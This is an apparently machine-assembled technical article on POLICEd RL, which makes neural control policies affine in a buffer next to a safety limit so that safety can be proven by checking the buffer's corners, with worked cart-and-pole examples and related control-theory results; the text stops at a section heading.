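# Learned control policies that are affine near a safety constraint, and how their safety is checked by algebra

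## Learned controllers, safety constraints and piecewise affine networks

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that takes measurements of a physical system and returns the next command for its motors. Because training sets its parameters, engineers can use it on machines whose equations they do not have, but it is also hard to prove that the machine will never cross a safety limit. One way to get such a proof is to force the network to compute a simple function near the limit, namely an affine one (a linear map plus a constant).

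A common test case is a cart on a rail with a pole hinged to its top. In the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, a standard simulated version, the controller pushes the cart left or right with up to 3 newtons of force. The pole counts as upright while it leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) from vertical, and a run ends when it leans further or after 1,000 time steps.

The state s consists of four numbers: the cart's position x, the pole's angle θ, and their rates of change in time, ẋ and θ̇. The action a is the force. The policy μ, here the trained network, computes the action from the state, a = μ(s). The dynamics f give the state's rate of change, ṡ = f(s, a). Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed loop, ṡ = f(s, μ(s)), in which each push changes the state and the policy computes the next push from the new state. Safety is a property of the closed loop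 rather than of the network alone, because the same network may let a heavier pole fall.

Reinforcement learning trains such a policy by trial and error. The simulator gives a reward of 1 for each step with the pole upright, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total. A good network soon earns the full 1,000, but this is weak evidence about how it behaves near the 0.2-radian limit. By default, every run starts with all four state variables within 0.01 of zero, so a competent policy stays far from the limit during testing. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) trained a conventional network on this task until it earned the maximum reward. They then restarted the pendulum from a range of angles and angular speeds, and the network let the pole fall from starting states where their constrained policy kept it up.

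Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it takes at least n test runs to be confident that a policy fails less often than once in n runs. They trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stand, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Ten thousand test runs would miss a fault that rare about nine times in ten. They then fitted a second network to the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent and tested from starting positions that this network rated as dangerous, which cut the search for a failure to a median of 33 episodes. This is a good way to find a fault, but if the search finds none, the policy could still fail from a starting position that nobody tried, and the possible positions form a continuum.

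### Three levels of constraint satisfaction

The amount of proof a limit needs depends on how strictly it must hold. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) distinguishes three levels of strictness. We write c for a quantity that is positive exactly when the system is over the limit. For a pole leaning to the right, c = θ − 0.2.

At the weakest level, training only encourages the policy to keep c at or below zero. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever c is positive, or sets a limit on the expected total violation over a run, the kind of constraint that *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) handles. Because this limit applies to an average, individual runs can still fail. For example, a policy that drops the pole in one run out of twenty and has no violations in the rest meets a limit of 0.05 violations per run.

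A probabilistic constraint requires c ≤ 0 with probability at least p. The formula of Brunke and colleagues applies this requirement to each time step separately, so a violation can still be likely over a long run. For example, if p = 0.999 and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains policies for humanoid and aerial robots, instead constrains whole trajectories.

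A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every moment. The constraints considered from here on have the affine form Cs ≤ d, where C is a row of numbers that picks out or combines parts of the state and d is the limit. The number y = Cs is called the constrained output. For the pole, with s = (x, θ, ẋ, θ̇), setting C = (0, 1, 0, 0) and d = 0.2 gives θ ≤ 0.2. Limiting the lean to the left requires a second inequality, −θ ≤ 0.2.

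*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breached voltage limit in a power grid. It finds soft constraints adequate for exploration in simulation or for minor overshoots that the system can recover from. The hard methods in the review need an accurate model of the system, whereas penalty methods need no explicit model, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts as their main advantage.

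### Black-box dynamics and relative degree

Often no such model is available. A system has black-box dynamics when an engineer can run it, or a simulator of it, from a given state with a given action and record the result, but does not have the equations for f. Bouvier and colleagues want to enforce a hard constraint in this setting. Measurements alone cannot guarantee that the constraint holds, because finitely many samples do not determine an arbitrary function. The guarantee also requires an assumption about how far f departs from an affine function near the limit, and is only as reliable as that assumption.

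The designer also has to know how directly the action affects the constrained quantity. Take the cart without its pole, with mass m and a motor that applies the force a, so its acceleration is ẍ = a/m. Suppose first that the cart has a speed limit. The constrained output is y = ẋ, and its first derivative, ẏ = a/m, contains the action. A cart at the speed limit can therefore start to slow down at once.

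The limit can also be on position, for instance a wall at the end of the rail. The output is then y = x. Its first derivative, ẏ = ẋ, does not contain the force, but its second derivative, ÿ = a/m, does. The relative degree ρ of a constraint is the number of times the output must be differentiated before the action appears, so the speed limit has ρ = 1 and the position limit has ρ = 2. This difference comes from the cart's inertia. A 1-kilogram cart moving at 1 metre per second, with 3 newtons of braking force, needs about 17 centimetres to stop. If it is 10 centimetres from the wall, it will hit the wall under any policy.

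The 0.2-radian limit on the pole also has ρ = 2, because the force acts on the pole's angular acceleration. A pole at 0.2 radians that is still falling outwards will be over the limit at the next instant whatever the cart does. *POLICEd RL* therefore confines its theory to ρ = 1, and on the pendulum it instead constrains the angular velocity θ̇, which must not become positive while θ is between 0.1 and 0.2 radians. A second paper, *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024), covers higher relative degrees. ρ can be found without the equations of motion, by knowing from first principles that a force sets an acceleration.

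### ReLU networks as piecewise affine functions

So far the policy could have been any function, but the proof method depends on a property of networks built from ReLU neurons, the most common kind. A ReLU neuron computes an affine function z of its inputs and returns max(0, z).

Consider a network with one input, the position x of the 1-kilogram cart in metres, two neurons, and one output, the force in newtons:

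a = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1) − 1

The first neuron switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = 1. The formula is a straight line below, between and above these thresholds, so the network has three pieces.

| Position | First neuron | Second neuron | Force a |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | off | off | −1 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | on | off | 2x − 1 |
| x > 1 | on | on | 2x − 4(x − 1) − 1 = 3 − 2x |

The pieces meet without a jump, with a force of −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 1. An input's activation pattern records which neurons are on, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The patterns here are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The pattern (0, 1) never occurs, because any x above 1 is also above 0.

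Larger networks work the same way. Once the activation pattern is fixed, each neuron that is on passes its value through unchanged and each neuron that is off contributes zero, so the network reduces to a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) writes the network as a sum over regions of the input space, each with its own slope matrix and offset. This description is exact for ReLU and some related activation functions, such as the leaky ReLU and the absolute value, but not for smooth ones.

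Each region is also convex, which means that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves this by induction over the layers. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space, so fixing its state keeps only the points on one side. Once the states of the first layer are fixed, the value entering each second-layer neuron is an affine function of the network's input, so that neuron's boundary is flat too, and the same reasoning applies to later layers. Cutting a convex set along a flat boundary leaves a convex set on each side, so the region remains convex after every layer.

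### Affine inequalities on a polytope

A polytope, in the sense needed here, is a bounded convex region with flat faces, and its vertices are its corner points. An interval has two vertices, a triangle three, and a box in n dimensions 2ⁿ, so a box in the four-dimensional state space of the cart and pole has 16. Every point s of a polytope with vertices v₁, …, v_N is a weighted average of them:

s = α₁v₁ + … + α_N v_N, with every α_k ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α_N = 1

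Let g(s) = Gs + h be an affine function with a single number as its value, and suppose that g(v_k) ≤ b at every vertex. Because the weights add up to 1, the constant h equals α₁h + … + α_N h, and it can be distributed over the vertices along with the linear part:

g(s) = α₁(Gv₁ + h) + … + α_N(Gv_N + h) = α₁g(v₁) + … + α_N g(v_N) ≤ b

The value at s is the same weighted average of the values at the corners, so if every corner value is at most b, the value at s is too. Checking the inequality at the finitely many corners therefore proves it for the whole region.

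For example, the 1-kilogram cart might have a speed limit of 2 metres per second and follow the affine policy a = 1 − x/2 − ẋ in the box of states with x between 0 and 2 metres and ẋ between 1 and 2 metres per second. At the four corners (x, ẋ) = (0, 1), (2, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the force is 0, −1, −1 and −2. The state (0.5, 1.2) is the average of those corners with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. Averaging the corner forces with the same weights gives −0.45, which matches the formula. Every state in the box is a weighted average of the corners, and no corner force is positive, so the cart does not speed up anywhere in the box.

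If the two-neuron network above, which ignores the speed, replaces this policy, the force is −1 at x = 0 and x = 2. The cart therefore brakes at all four corners, and harder at one of them than before. Halfway along, at x = 1, the force is +1. For a 1-kilogram cart, the change in ẋ²/2 equals the area under the curve of force against position. A cart that enters the stretch at 1.95 metres per second therefore slows to about 1.82 by x = 0.5, then speeds up to about 2.07 by x = 1.5. This breaks the speed limit, even though the policy passed the test at every corner.

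The argument fails because this network's value at an average of points need not equal the average of its values at those points. Testing only the corners would still work for a convex function, whose value at an average never exceeds the average of its values. But training does not guarantee that a network is convex, and the weight of −4 makes this one bend downwards at x = 1. Checking the corners of every affine piece inside the box would have caught the fault, but a large network may have a great many pieces to find and check. Bouvier and colleagues note that without an affine policy, one would have to test numerous intermediate points, depending on the smoothness of the policy and the size of the region.

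They avoid this by making the network affine where the test takes place. They define a buffer B next to the limit, the polytope of states for which Cs lies between d − w and d, where w is the buffer's width. The POLICE algorithm of Balestriero and LeCun shifts the network's biases so that all of B falls inside one affine piece, while the network can still be nonlinear outside B. They then use runs of the system to estimate the nonlinearity bound ε, an upper bound on how far the rate ẏ departs from some affine function of state and action over B. Finally, the vertex check requires the policy to move the state away from the limit fast enough that ẏ ≤ −2ε at every vertex of B. If the estimate of ε is not too low, a trajectory that starts below the limit and stays within the range of states under consideration cannot cross the limit.

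## Why checking the corners of a buffer can be enough

Safety depends on ẏ, the rate at which the state approaches the limit, and ẏ depends on both the policy and the dynamics. If both are affine over the buffer, ẏ is an affine function of the state, so its largest value occurs at a corner. If only the policy is affine, ẏ can be larger between the corners than at any of them, and a system can pass the check at every corner and still break the limit.

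### A system that passes at every corner and still crosses

Consider a system with two state variables, the constrained output y and a number p that stays constant during a run:

ẏ = 2p(1 − p) + a, ṗ = 0

The limit is y ≤ 1. The buffer is the rectangle of states with y between 0.8 and 1 and p between 0 and 1, so its width w is 0.2. Suppose the policy returns a = −0.1 everywhere in the buffer. This policy is constant, and therefore affine, so the corner argument applies to it. At each of the four corners, p is either 0 or 1, so the term 2p(1 − p) is zero and y falls at 0.1 per second.

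At p = 0.5, however, that term equals 0.5, and y rises at 0.4 per second. A run that starts at y = 0.9 with p = 0.5 reaches the limit after 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 seconds, with y still rising.

To rule this out, the corner rates have to be negative by a margin that covers the bulge between the corners. The nonlinearity bound ε measures the bulge by comparing the true rate with an affine function. Here the function 0.25 + a gives a valid bound of ε = 0.25, because the true rate is 0.25 below it at p = 0 and p = 1, and 0.25 above it at p = 0.5. No other affine function gives a smaller bound. The term 2p(1 − p) is 0 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. An affine function within e of zero at both ends is at most e in the middle, so its error there is at least 0.5 − e. Either e or 0.5 − e must be at least 0.25.

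### The safety theorem and its proof

The central theorem of *POLICEd RL*, by Bouvier and colleagues, sets the margin at 2ε. It has six hypotheses:

1. The dynamics are deterministic, ṡ = f(s, a), and f is continuous. The states under consideration form a bounded polytope S, and the available actions form a closed, bounded and convex set.
2. The safety requirement is a single affine inequality, Cs ≤ d.
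3. The buffer B contains every state in S for which Cs lies between d − w and d.
4. On B the policy is affine, μ(s) = Ds + e, and it returns only available actions.
5. Some affine function ℓ(s, a) = Ms + Na + h satisfies |Cf(s, a) − ℓ(s, a)| ≤ ε for every state s in B and every available action a.
6. At every vertex v of B, the repulsion condition Cf(v, μ(v)) ≤ −2ε holds.

Any trajectory that starts with Cs < d therefore keeps Cs < d for as long as it stays in S. The repulsion condition does not contain the coefficients M, N and h, so the designer needs a valid ε but does not need to know which affine function goes with it.

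The proof begins at the corners, where it replaces the real system by the affine function. The real rate at a vertex v is at most −2ε, and ℓ differs from the real rate by at most ε. Therefore

ℓ(v, μ(v)) ≤ Cf(v, μ(v)) + ε ≤ −2ε + ε = −ε

This step uses up one ε, and what remains is a statement about an affine function at finitely many points.

Substituting μ(s) = Ds + e into ℓ gives (M + ND)s + (Ne + h), which is an affine function of the state alone. B is a polytope because it is the part of the polytope S between two parallel flat boundaries. The corner argument therefore applies, and ℓ(s, μ(s)) ≤ −ε everywhere in B, with the same margin ε as at the corners. The argument would fail for a policy with a kink inside B, as it did for the two-neuron network.

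The proof then returns from the affine function to the real system. At any state in B the real rate exceeds ℓ by at most ε:

ẏ = Cf(s, μ(s)) ≤ ℓ(s, μ(s)) + ε ≤ −ε + ε = 0

This uses up the other ε. In the whole buffer, y can fall or stand still but cannot rise.

Because y cannot rise in the buffer B, a trajectory that starts below the limit d never reaches it. Suppose one did, for the first time at time t₂. Let t₀ be the last time before t₂ at which y was equal to d − w, or the start of the run if the trajectory has been in the buffer from the beginning. Since y changes continuously, the state stays in B between t₀ and t₂, so y cannot rise during that time. But y is below d at t₀ and equal to d at t₂, which is a contradiction.

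This last step assumes that the trajectory stays in S. The buffer covers the approach to the limit only within S, so a trajectory could leave S sideways and pass the limit where nobody has checked the policy. In the pendulum experiment of *POLICEd RL*, the buffer covers cart speeds of up to 1 metre per second, and the theorem does not apply to a faster cart.

The trajectory must also start strictly below the limit d. Suppose ẏ = 0 for y ≤ d and ẏ = √(y − d) for y > d. This rate is continuous and never positive in the buffer, but a trajectory that starts exactly at d can follow y = d + t²/4 and exceed the limit.

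### Why the margin is 2ε

Together, the steps of the proof show that the rate at any state in B exceeds the weighted average of the corner rates by at most 2ε. The bound is 2ε because the corner rates can be up to ε below the affine function, while the rate in the interior can be up to ε above it.

Both happen in the example. When a = −0.1, the corner rates average −0.1, but the rate at p = 0.5 is −0.1 + 2(0.25) = 0.4. With ε = 0.25, the theorem requires a rate of at most −0.5 at the corners, so here a ≤ −0.5.

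| p | 2p(1 − p) | ẏ with a = −0.1 | ẏ with a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.275 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.275 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

With a = −0.5 the rate equals −2(p − 0.5)², which is never positive and is zero at p = 0.5. Any weaker constant push would let y rise there. The factor of 2 is therefore necessary, because the theorem would be false with a smaller margin.

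For other systems, the same margin is larger than necessary. Reversing the bulge gives ẏ = a − 2p(1 − p). The bound ε is still 0.25, because it depends only on the size of the departure from an affine function, not its direction. The theorem therefore still requires a ≤ −0.5, although a = −0.1 already makes y fall at every state in the buffer. So a policy that fails the vertex check may still be safe.

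The proof also needs the error bound only for the action that the policy takes, although the fifth hypothesis provides it for every available action. In their paper on higher relative degrees, Bouvier and colleagues define ε for a particular policy. This can give a smaller ε, but the designer has to estimate it again whenever training changes the policy in the buffer. A bound over all actions remains valid throughout training.

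### Discrete time and the width of the buffer

A simulator usually returns the state after a time step δt and not the derivative ṡ. Bouvier and colleagues therefore give a second version of the theorem for systems that move in steps, s_{j+1} = s_j + f(s_j, a_j)δt. The repulsion condition becomes a condition on one step from each vertex:

C(s_{j+1} − s_j) ≤ −2ε δt whenever s_j is a vertex of B

Dividing by δt gives the earlier condition, and the same reasoning shows that no step from a state in B increases y. But the end of the proof has to change. Because y no longer passes through every value on its way to the limit, a state below the buffer could jump over it.

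Suppose that in the example the policy returns a = −0.5 in the buffer but a = 1.5 at y = 0.75, which lies outside it. At p = 0.5 the rate there is 2 per second. A time step of 0.15 seconds moves y from 0.75 to 1.05, so the policy never applies its buffer action. A time step of 0.05 seconds moves y to 0.85, which is in the buffer. The next action is then −0.5, and y stays at 0.85.

The discrete theorem excludes such jumps by also assuming that, under the policy, y increases by at most w in a single step from any safe state. A step that takes the state from y < d to y ≥ d must then start at d − w or higher, which is in the buffer. No step from the buffer increases y, so no such step is possible. In the example, if y never rises faster than 2 per second below the limit, a buffer of width 0.2 is wide enough for time steps of up to 0.1 seconds.

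The discrete result covers only the states at the ends of the steps. If the physical system moves continuously while the computer holds each action fixed, y could still exceed d briefly between two measurements.

### What the buffer costs the task

In continuous time, the repulsion condition keeps trajectories away from the limit and also, though the theorem does not state this, out of the buffer. Suppose a trajectory starts below the buffer and later has y > d − w while still below the limit. Between the last time it had y = d − w and that later time, it was in B, where y cannot rise, so y could not have risen above d − w. The trajectory can touch the buffer's inner face but cannot go further.

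In practice, the policy therefore enforces the limit y ≤ d − w. In the example, no run that starts below 0.8 ever exceeds 0.8, even though values up to 1 are permitted. If the task requires reaching y = 0.9, no policy that meets the repulsion condition can complete it from a start below 0.8. The same group makes a related observation in its paper on higher relative degrees, where it notes that requiring ẏ ≤ 0 restricts the buffer to states already moving away from the limit, although the aim is to slow down and stop the states approaching it.

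The continuous-time theorem holds for any positive buffer width, so the designer can reduce the loss by making the buffer thinner. In discrete time the buffer has a minimum width, but the loss is also smaller. A step can carry the state from outside into the buffer, and y then cannot rise further until the state leaves.

### A condition that permits a slow approach

A less restrictive condition lets the state use the buffer. Far from the limit a moderate rise in y does no harm, while at the limit y must not rise at all. The permitted rate can therefore shrink with the remaining distance d − Cs. Choose a positive constant κ, measured per second, and require

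Cf(v, μ(v)) ≤ κ(d − Cv) − 2ε at every vertex v of B

At the corners on the limit, where Cv = d, the requirement is unchanged. At the corners on the inner face, where Cv = d − w, the rate may now be as high as κw − 2ε. Setting κ = 0 restores the original condition.

The new condition extends from the corners to the whole buffer because the added term is itself affine in the state. Replacing the real rate by ℓ costs one ε, as before, and gives

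ℓ(v, μ(v)) − κ(d − Cv) ≤ −ε

at every vertex. The left-hand side is an affine function of v, so the inequality holds at every weighted average of the vertices. Returning to the real system costs the other ε, and the result is

ẏ ≤ κ(d − y) everywhere in B

Checking the corners would not be enough if the allowance were, say, κ(d − Cs)². The square of an average distance is smaller than the average of the squares, so a policy could stay within that allowance at every corner and exceed it between them.

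To see that the limit still holds, write z = d − y for the remaining distance. The inequality becomes ż ≥ −κz, which means that z·e^(κt) never decreases while the state is in the buffer. Hence

z(t) ≥ z(t₀)·e^(−κ(t − t₀))

The distance may shrink towards zero, but it stays positive if the trajectory enters the buffer with a positive distance. This argument replaces the last step of the earlier proof, and the other steps still hold.

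With κ = 2.5 per second in the example, κw = 0.5, and the condition requires a ≤ 0 at the two corners with y = 0.8 and a ≤ −0.5 at the two with y = 1. The affine policy a = 2 − 2.5y meets all four requirements with equality. At p = 0.5 the closed loop is ẏ = 2.5(1 − y), so a run that enters the buffer at 0.8 reaches about 0.984 after one second and approaches 1 without reaching it. At p = 0.2 the run settles at 0.928. At p = 0 it stays at 0.8, because the bulge is absent there and the margin of 0.5 is unnecessary. Doubling κ to 5 permits a = 4.5 − 5y, which lets even the run with p = 0 rise to 0.9.

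*POLICEd RL* does not use this condition, but its sequel uses the same inequality for a different purpose, which is to slow a moving system before it reaches the limit. This is needed because the action there cannot set ẏ directly. Bouvier and colleagues bound the speed of approach by β(y_max − y), where y_max is the limit and β corresponds to κ, and derive the same exponential bound on the remaining distance. Their vertex condition also combines a margin of 2ε with a term that varies affinely over the buffer. Control barrier functions, a standard safety tool when a model is available, also commonly limit the approach rate in proportion to the remaining distance.

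Letting the state slowly approach the limit, as a = 2 − 2.5y does, leaves less time to notice a mistake in ε. Suppose the bulge in the example is really 2.4p(1 − p), so the correct bound is 0.3, but the designer has used 0.25. Neither policy then has a valid guarantee, and at p = 0.5 both fail. Under the constant policy a = −0.5, y rises at 0.1 per second and takes 2 seconds to cross the buffer. Under a = 2 − 2.5y, the crossing takes about 0.7 seconds.

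A discrete-time version also needs a limit on κ. If a step may increase y by at most κδt(d − y), at least a fraction 1 − κδt of the distance d − y remains, so κδt must be less than 1. With κ = 2.5 and time steps of 0.1 seconds, at least three quarters of the distance remains after each step. The requirement on the buffer's width still applies, because it concerns steps that begin outside the buffer.

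### Where the argument comes from

Control theorists used the corner argument on hybrid systems long before anyone applied it to a neural network. In a hybrid system, a computer switches between modes of operation as the physical state crosses from one region into another. To control the switching, a designer has to determine which faces of a region the state can leave through.

Habets and van Schuppen (2000), in *A Control Problem for Affine Dynamical Systems on a Full-Dimensional Simplex*, solved this for affine dynamics on a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to n dimensions. They wanted every trajectory to leave through one chosen face. To stop trajectories leaving through another face, it is enough that the velocity does not point outwards at that face's vertices, since an affine velocity then does not point outwards anywhere on the face. Because the simplex has n + 1 vertices,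 the designer can pick a suitable action at each vertex, and exactly one affine policy produces those actions.

On polytopes other than simplices, an affine policy's actions at the vertices are not independent. An affine function of two variables has three coefficients, but a rectangle has four corners, so the actions at one pair of opposite corners must have the same sum as those at the other pair. The 2004 journal paper *A control problem for affine dynamical systems on a full-dimensional polytope* handles general polytopes by allowing the policy to be piecewise affine, and finds that the necessary and the sufficient conditions coincide on simplices. The buffer of a POLICEd policy is usually not a simplex, so training has to find corner actions that a single affine function can produce.

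The closest precursor to the safety theorem is a 2005 result by Habets and van Schuppen. *Control to facet problems for affine systems on simplices and polytopes* shows that an affine policy keeps an affine system inside a polytope forever if and only if the policy returns available actions at all the vertices and, at the vertices of each face, the velocity does not point outwards through that face. Both conditions are linear inequalities in the policy's coefficients, so standard software can find a solution or show that none exists. Forcing the state out through a chosen face in finite time is harder. Moarref, Ornik and Broucke note that the early approaches to that task led either to conservative conditions or to bilinear inequalities, which are computationally hard. The safety half of the problem does not have this difficulty.

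Unlike the 2005 theorem, *POLICEd RL* blocks only one face, the one at the safety limit. It must therefore assume that the trajectory stays in S, which Habets and van Schuppen prove. But *POLICEd RL* imposes its inequality at all the corners of the buffer, while the 2005 theorem checks the limit only at the corners that lie on it. The condition with κ lies between the two. As κ grows, the requirement at the inner corners weakens until it no longer restricts the policy, and only the corners on the limit matter.

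Girard and Martin (2011), in *Synthesis for Constrained Nonlinear Systems Using Hybridization and Robust Controllers on Simplices*, extended the argument to nonlinear systems. They divide the state space into simplices and approximate the dynamics on each one by an affine model plus a disturbance, which can take any value in a set large enough to contain the approximation error. To block a face, they require the model's outward velocity at each vertex of the face to be at most minus the largest outward disturbance. This margin appears only once because they have the system's equations and can calculate the model's velocity at the vertices directly, so they allow for the approximation error only when going from the model back to the real system. In *POLICEd RL*, the designer measures the real rate at the vertices without knowing the affine function, so the margin appears twice, once for the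 step from the real system to the model and once for the step back.

This does not always make the older method less demanding. At the vertices, its model exactly matches the part of the dynamics that does not involve the action. In the example, that part is 2p(1 − p), which is zero at all four corners, so the model sets it to zero throughout the buffer. The error then ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the requirement is a ≤ −0.5 at the two corners with y = 1, the same number as 2ε. The method is less demanding when the bulge points the other way. For ẏ = a − 2p(1 − p), the error ranges from −0.5 to 0, so the largest outward disturbance is zero. The requirement is then only a ≤ 0, which avoids the excess caution of using a single number ε that ignores the error's direction.

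Girard and Martin can make the error as small as they like by using smaller simplices, but according to their bound, halving it takes about 2ⁿ times as many simplices in n dimensions. They tested the method on a pendulum mounted on a cart. A POLICEd policy needs only one region, next to the limit, with whatever ε the dynamics have there. Bouvier and colleagues consider work on piecewise affine systems more closely related to their own than the other control methods they review. The one difference they single out is that this work assumes known dynamics.

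## Choosing the buffer, bounding the nonlinearity and testing feasibility

The safety theorem assumes a buffer B and a valid bound ε, and the designer has to find both before training. The designer first checks that the action appears in ẏ, since the rest of the work is pointless otherwise. The designer then chooses the buffer's width based on how far the system can move in one time step, finds ε for that buffer, and uses ε to test whether any policy can meet the repulsion condition.

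### Confirming that the relative degree is 1

The designer can usually tell from physical knowledge whether the action affects how fast y changes. If doubt remains, they can run the simulator twice from the same state with different actions and see whether y changes at different rates.

This comparison can mislead when made over a whole time step, because a force also shifts the position slightly during the step. With a step of 0.02 seconds, a force of 3 newtons changes the 1-kilogram cart's average velocity over the step by 0.03 metres per second, so position seems to respond to the force at once. But halving the step halves the effect, which indicates that position has a relative degree above 1. If the constrained output is the cart's speed, the same force changes ẏ by 3 metres per second squared at any step length.

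Bouvier and colleagues show why the method needs ρ = 1, using the affine function ℓ(s, a) = Ms + Na + h that approximates ẏ. If N is not zero and the actions have no limits, a strong enough constant push makes ℓ as negative as the designer likes at every vertex. If N is zero, no policy affects ℓ, so the buffer repels the state only if the system drifts away from the limit by itself. They also advise giving ℓ the same relative degree as the real system, since a mismatch makes ε larger than necessary.

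### The width of the buffer

In discrete time, the theorem requires that no step under the policy raises y by more than the buffer width w. The policy does not exist yet, so w is based on the largest increase over all available actions, which no policy can exceed. Bouvier and colleagues sample random states and actions, record the next state for each pair, and set w to the largest increase in y they find. Their first example is a point that moves in a unit square at up to 1 unit per second in each direction. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, it can rise by at most 0.1 per step, so they place a buffer of that width directly under a barrier at height 0.7.

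A random sample tends to underestimate the largest step, which usually takes the strongest action in the least favourable state. The designer can reduce this risk by including the extreme actions in the sample and adding a margin to the result. Take again the system from the previous section,

ẏ = 2p(1 − p) + a, ṗ = 0

with the limit y ≤ 1, and suppose now that the motor can supply only actions between −0.6 and 0.6. The output y rises fastest at p = 0.5 with a = 0.6, at 1.1 per second. With time steps of 0.1 seconds the largest step is 0.11, so the buffer from y = 0.8 to y = 1 is wide enough.

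The width condition is slightly stricter than safety requires. The buffer has to prevent a jump from below it to the limit or beyond, but the condition also counts harmless large steps that start far below the limit and end below it. A narrower buffer can therefore be safe for a system that moves quickly only when it is far from the limit.

Widening the buffer also means that the policy has to be affine over a larger region and that ε can only grow or stay the same, since an affine function that fits the larger region within ε also fits the smaller one. The same is true of extending the buffer in other directions. If the buffer in the example covered only values of p from 0 to 0.5, the smallest valid ε would fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, but the guarantee would not cover runs with a larger p. On the pendulum, Bouvier and colleagues end the buffer at cart positions of ±0.9, because at ±1 the cart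 bounces back and its velocity changes abruptly. An affine function fits such a jump badly, so including it would raise ε.

### Counting the vertices

If the state space S is a box and the constraint limits a single state variable, the buffer is also a box. With n state variables, it has 2ⁿ vertices, which is 16 for the cart and pole, 1,024 for ten variables and 1,048,576 for twenty. The sloping buffers that Bouvier and colleagues use for position limits have somewhat fewer vertices (12 instead of 16 for the cart and pole), but the number still doubles with each added variable that the constraint does not involve.

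Checking the repulsion condition requires one simulated step from every vertex, and training repeats the check many times. A simulator that runs 10,000 steps per second finishes one check in under two minutes for twenty variables, but takes about 30 hours for thirty. Bouvier and colleagues list this growth among the limitations of their method. On a physical robot, even 16 vertices may be too many, because half of them lie on the limit the robot must not cross.

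### Estimating ε from sampled transitions

To estimate ε, Bouvier and colleagues draw states from the buffer and actions from the available range, run one time step from each, and divide the change in the state by δt to get a rate. They then fit an affine function of state and action to these rates by least squares, which minimises the average squared error. By definition, however, ε must be at least as large as the error at every state and action, so the designer has to use the fit's largest error, not its average.

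In the example, if the samples are spread evenly over p from 0 to 1, the least-squares fit replaces the term 2p(1 − p) with its mean, 1/3, so the fitted function is 1/3 + a. The true rate is 1/3 below this function at p = 0 and p = 1, and 1/6 above it at p = 0.5, so the largest error is 1/3. This is a valid ε, but 0.25 + a, the fit that minimizes the largest error, reduces it to 0.25. With ε = 1/3, the repulsion condition requires a ≤ −0.667 at the corners instead of a ≤ −0.5, so the policy is safe but pushes harder than it has to.

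Least-squares software often reports the root-mean-square error, which here is √(2/15 − 1/9), or about 0.149. A designer who mistakes this number for ε will accept a constant push of a = −0.298, because y then falls at 0.298 per second at all four corners. But at p = 0.5, y rises at about 0.2 per second, and a run that starts there with y = 0.9 crosses the limit after half a second.

ε = 1/3 is stricter than necessary because of the fit's constant term, which the designer can correct without new data. The errors range from −1/3 to +1/6. Lowering the fitted function by 1/12, to 0.25 + a, centres them between −0.25 and +0.25. Centring the errors of any fit in this way reduces ε to half the distance between the lowest and highest error. The designer can also find the fit with the smallest worst-case error directly, by choosing M, N and h to minimise ε while keeping every sampled rate within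 ε of Ms + Na + h. Because the objective and constraints are linear, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

Even the largest error in the sample can underestimate the true maximum. Suppose the designer samples p at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The bulge is 0.18, 0.42, 0.5, 0.42 and 0.18 at these points, and both fitting methods give the function 0.34 + a with a largest sampled error of 0.16. The repulsion condition then permits a = −0.32, and y rises at 0.18 per second at p = 0.5. The sample included this most dangerous value of p but not the ends of the range, where the bulge vanishes, so the bulge looked flatter than it is.

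Adding the buffer's vertices to the sample solves the problem in this case, because the fit with the smallest worst-case error over all seven points has the correct error of 0.25. This takes little extra work, since the repulsion condition requires runs from the vertices anyway. But a narrow peak in the interior could still lie between the sampled points. Bouvier and colleagues acknowledge that an ε estimated from data may fail at states missing from the data, and conclude that the designer has to overestimate it. In their first paper on the method, they warn that too large a value makes the repulsion condition harder to learn, and they leave open how to find an upper bound for general high-dimensional systems.

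### Products of state and action

The definition of ε covers every available action, so the sample has to vary the actions as well as the states. Covering every action can make ε large even for a system that is easy to control. Suppose that ẏ = ka, where the action a lies between −1 and 1 and the motor's strength k, which stays constant during a run, lies between 1 and 3. Any negative action moves the state away from the limit. But the product ka is not affine in k and a. Its best affine approximation is 2a, with an error of (k − 2)a, so ε = 1. The repulsion condition then requires a rate of −2 or less at every vertex. At k = 1 the lowest achievable rate is −1, so no policy can satisfy the condition.

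In their later paper, Bouvier and colleagues define ε along one particular policy, which removes the difficulty here. Under the constant policy a = −1, the rate is −k, which is exactly affine in the state, so ε = 0 and the policy passes the test easily.

### Bounding the error between the samples

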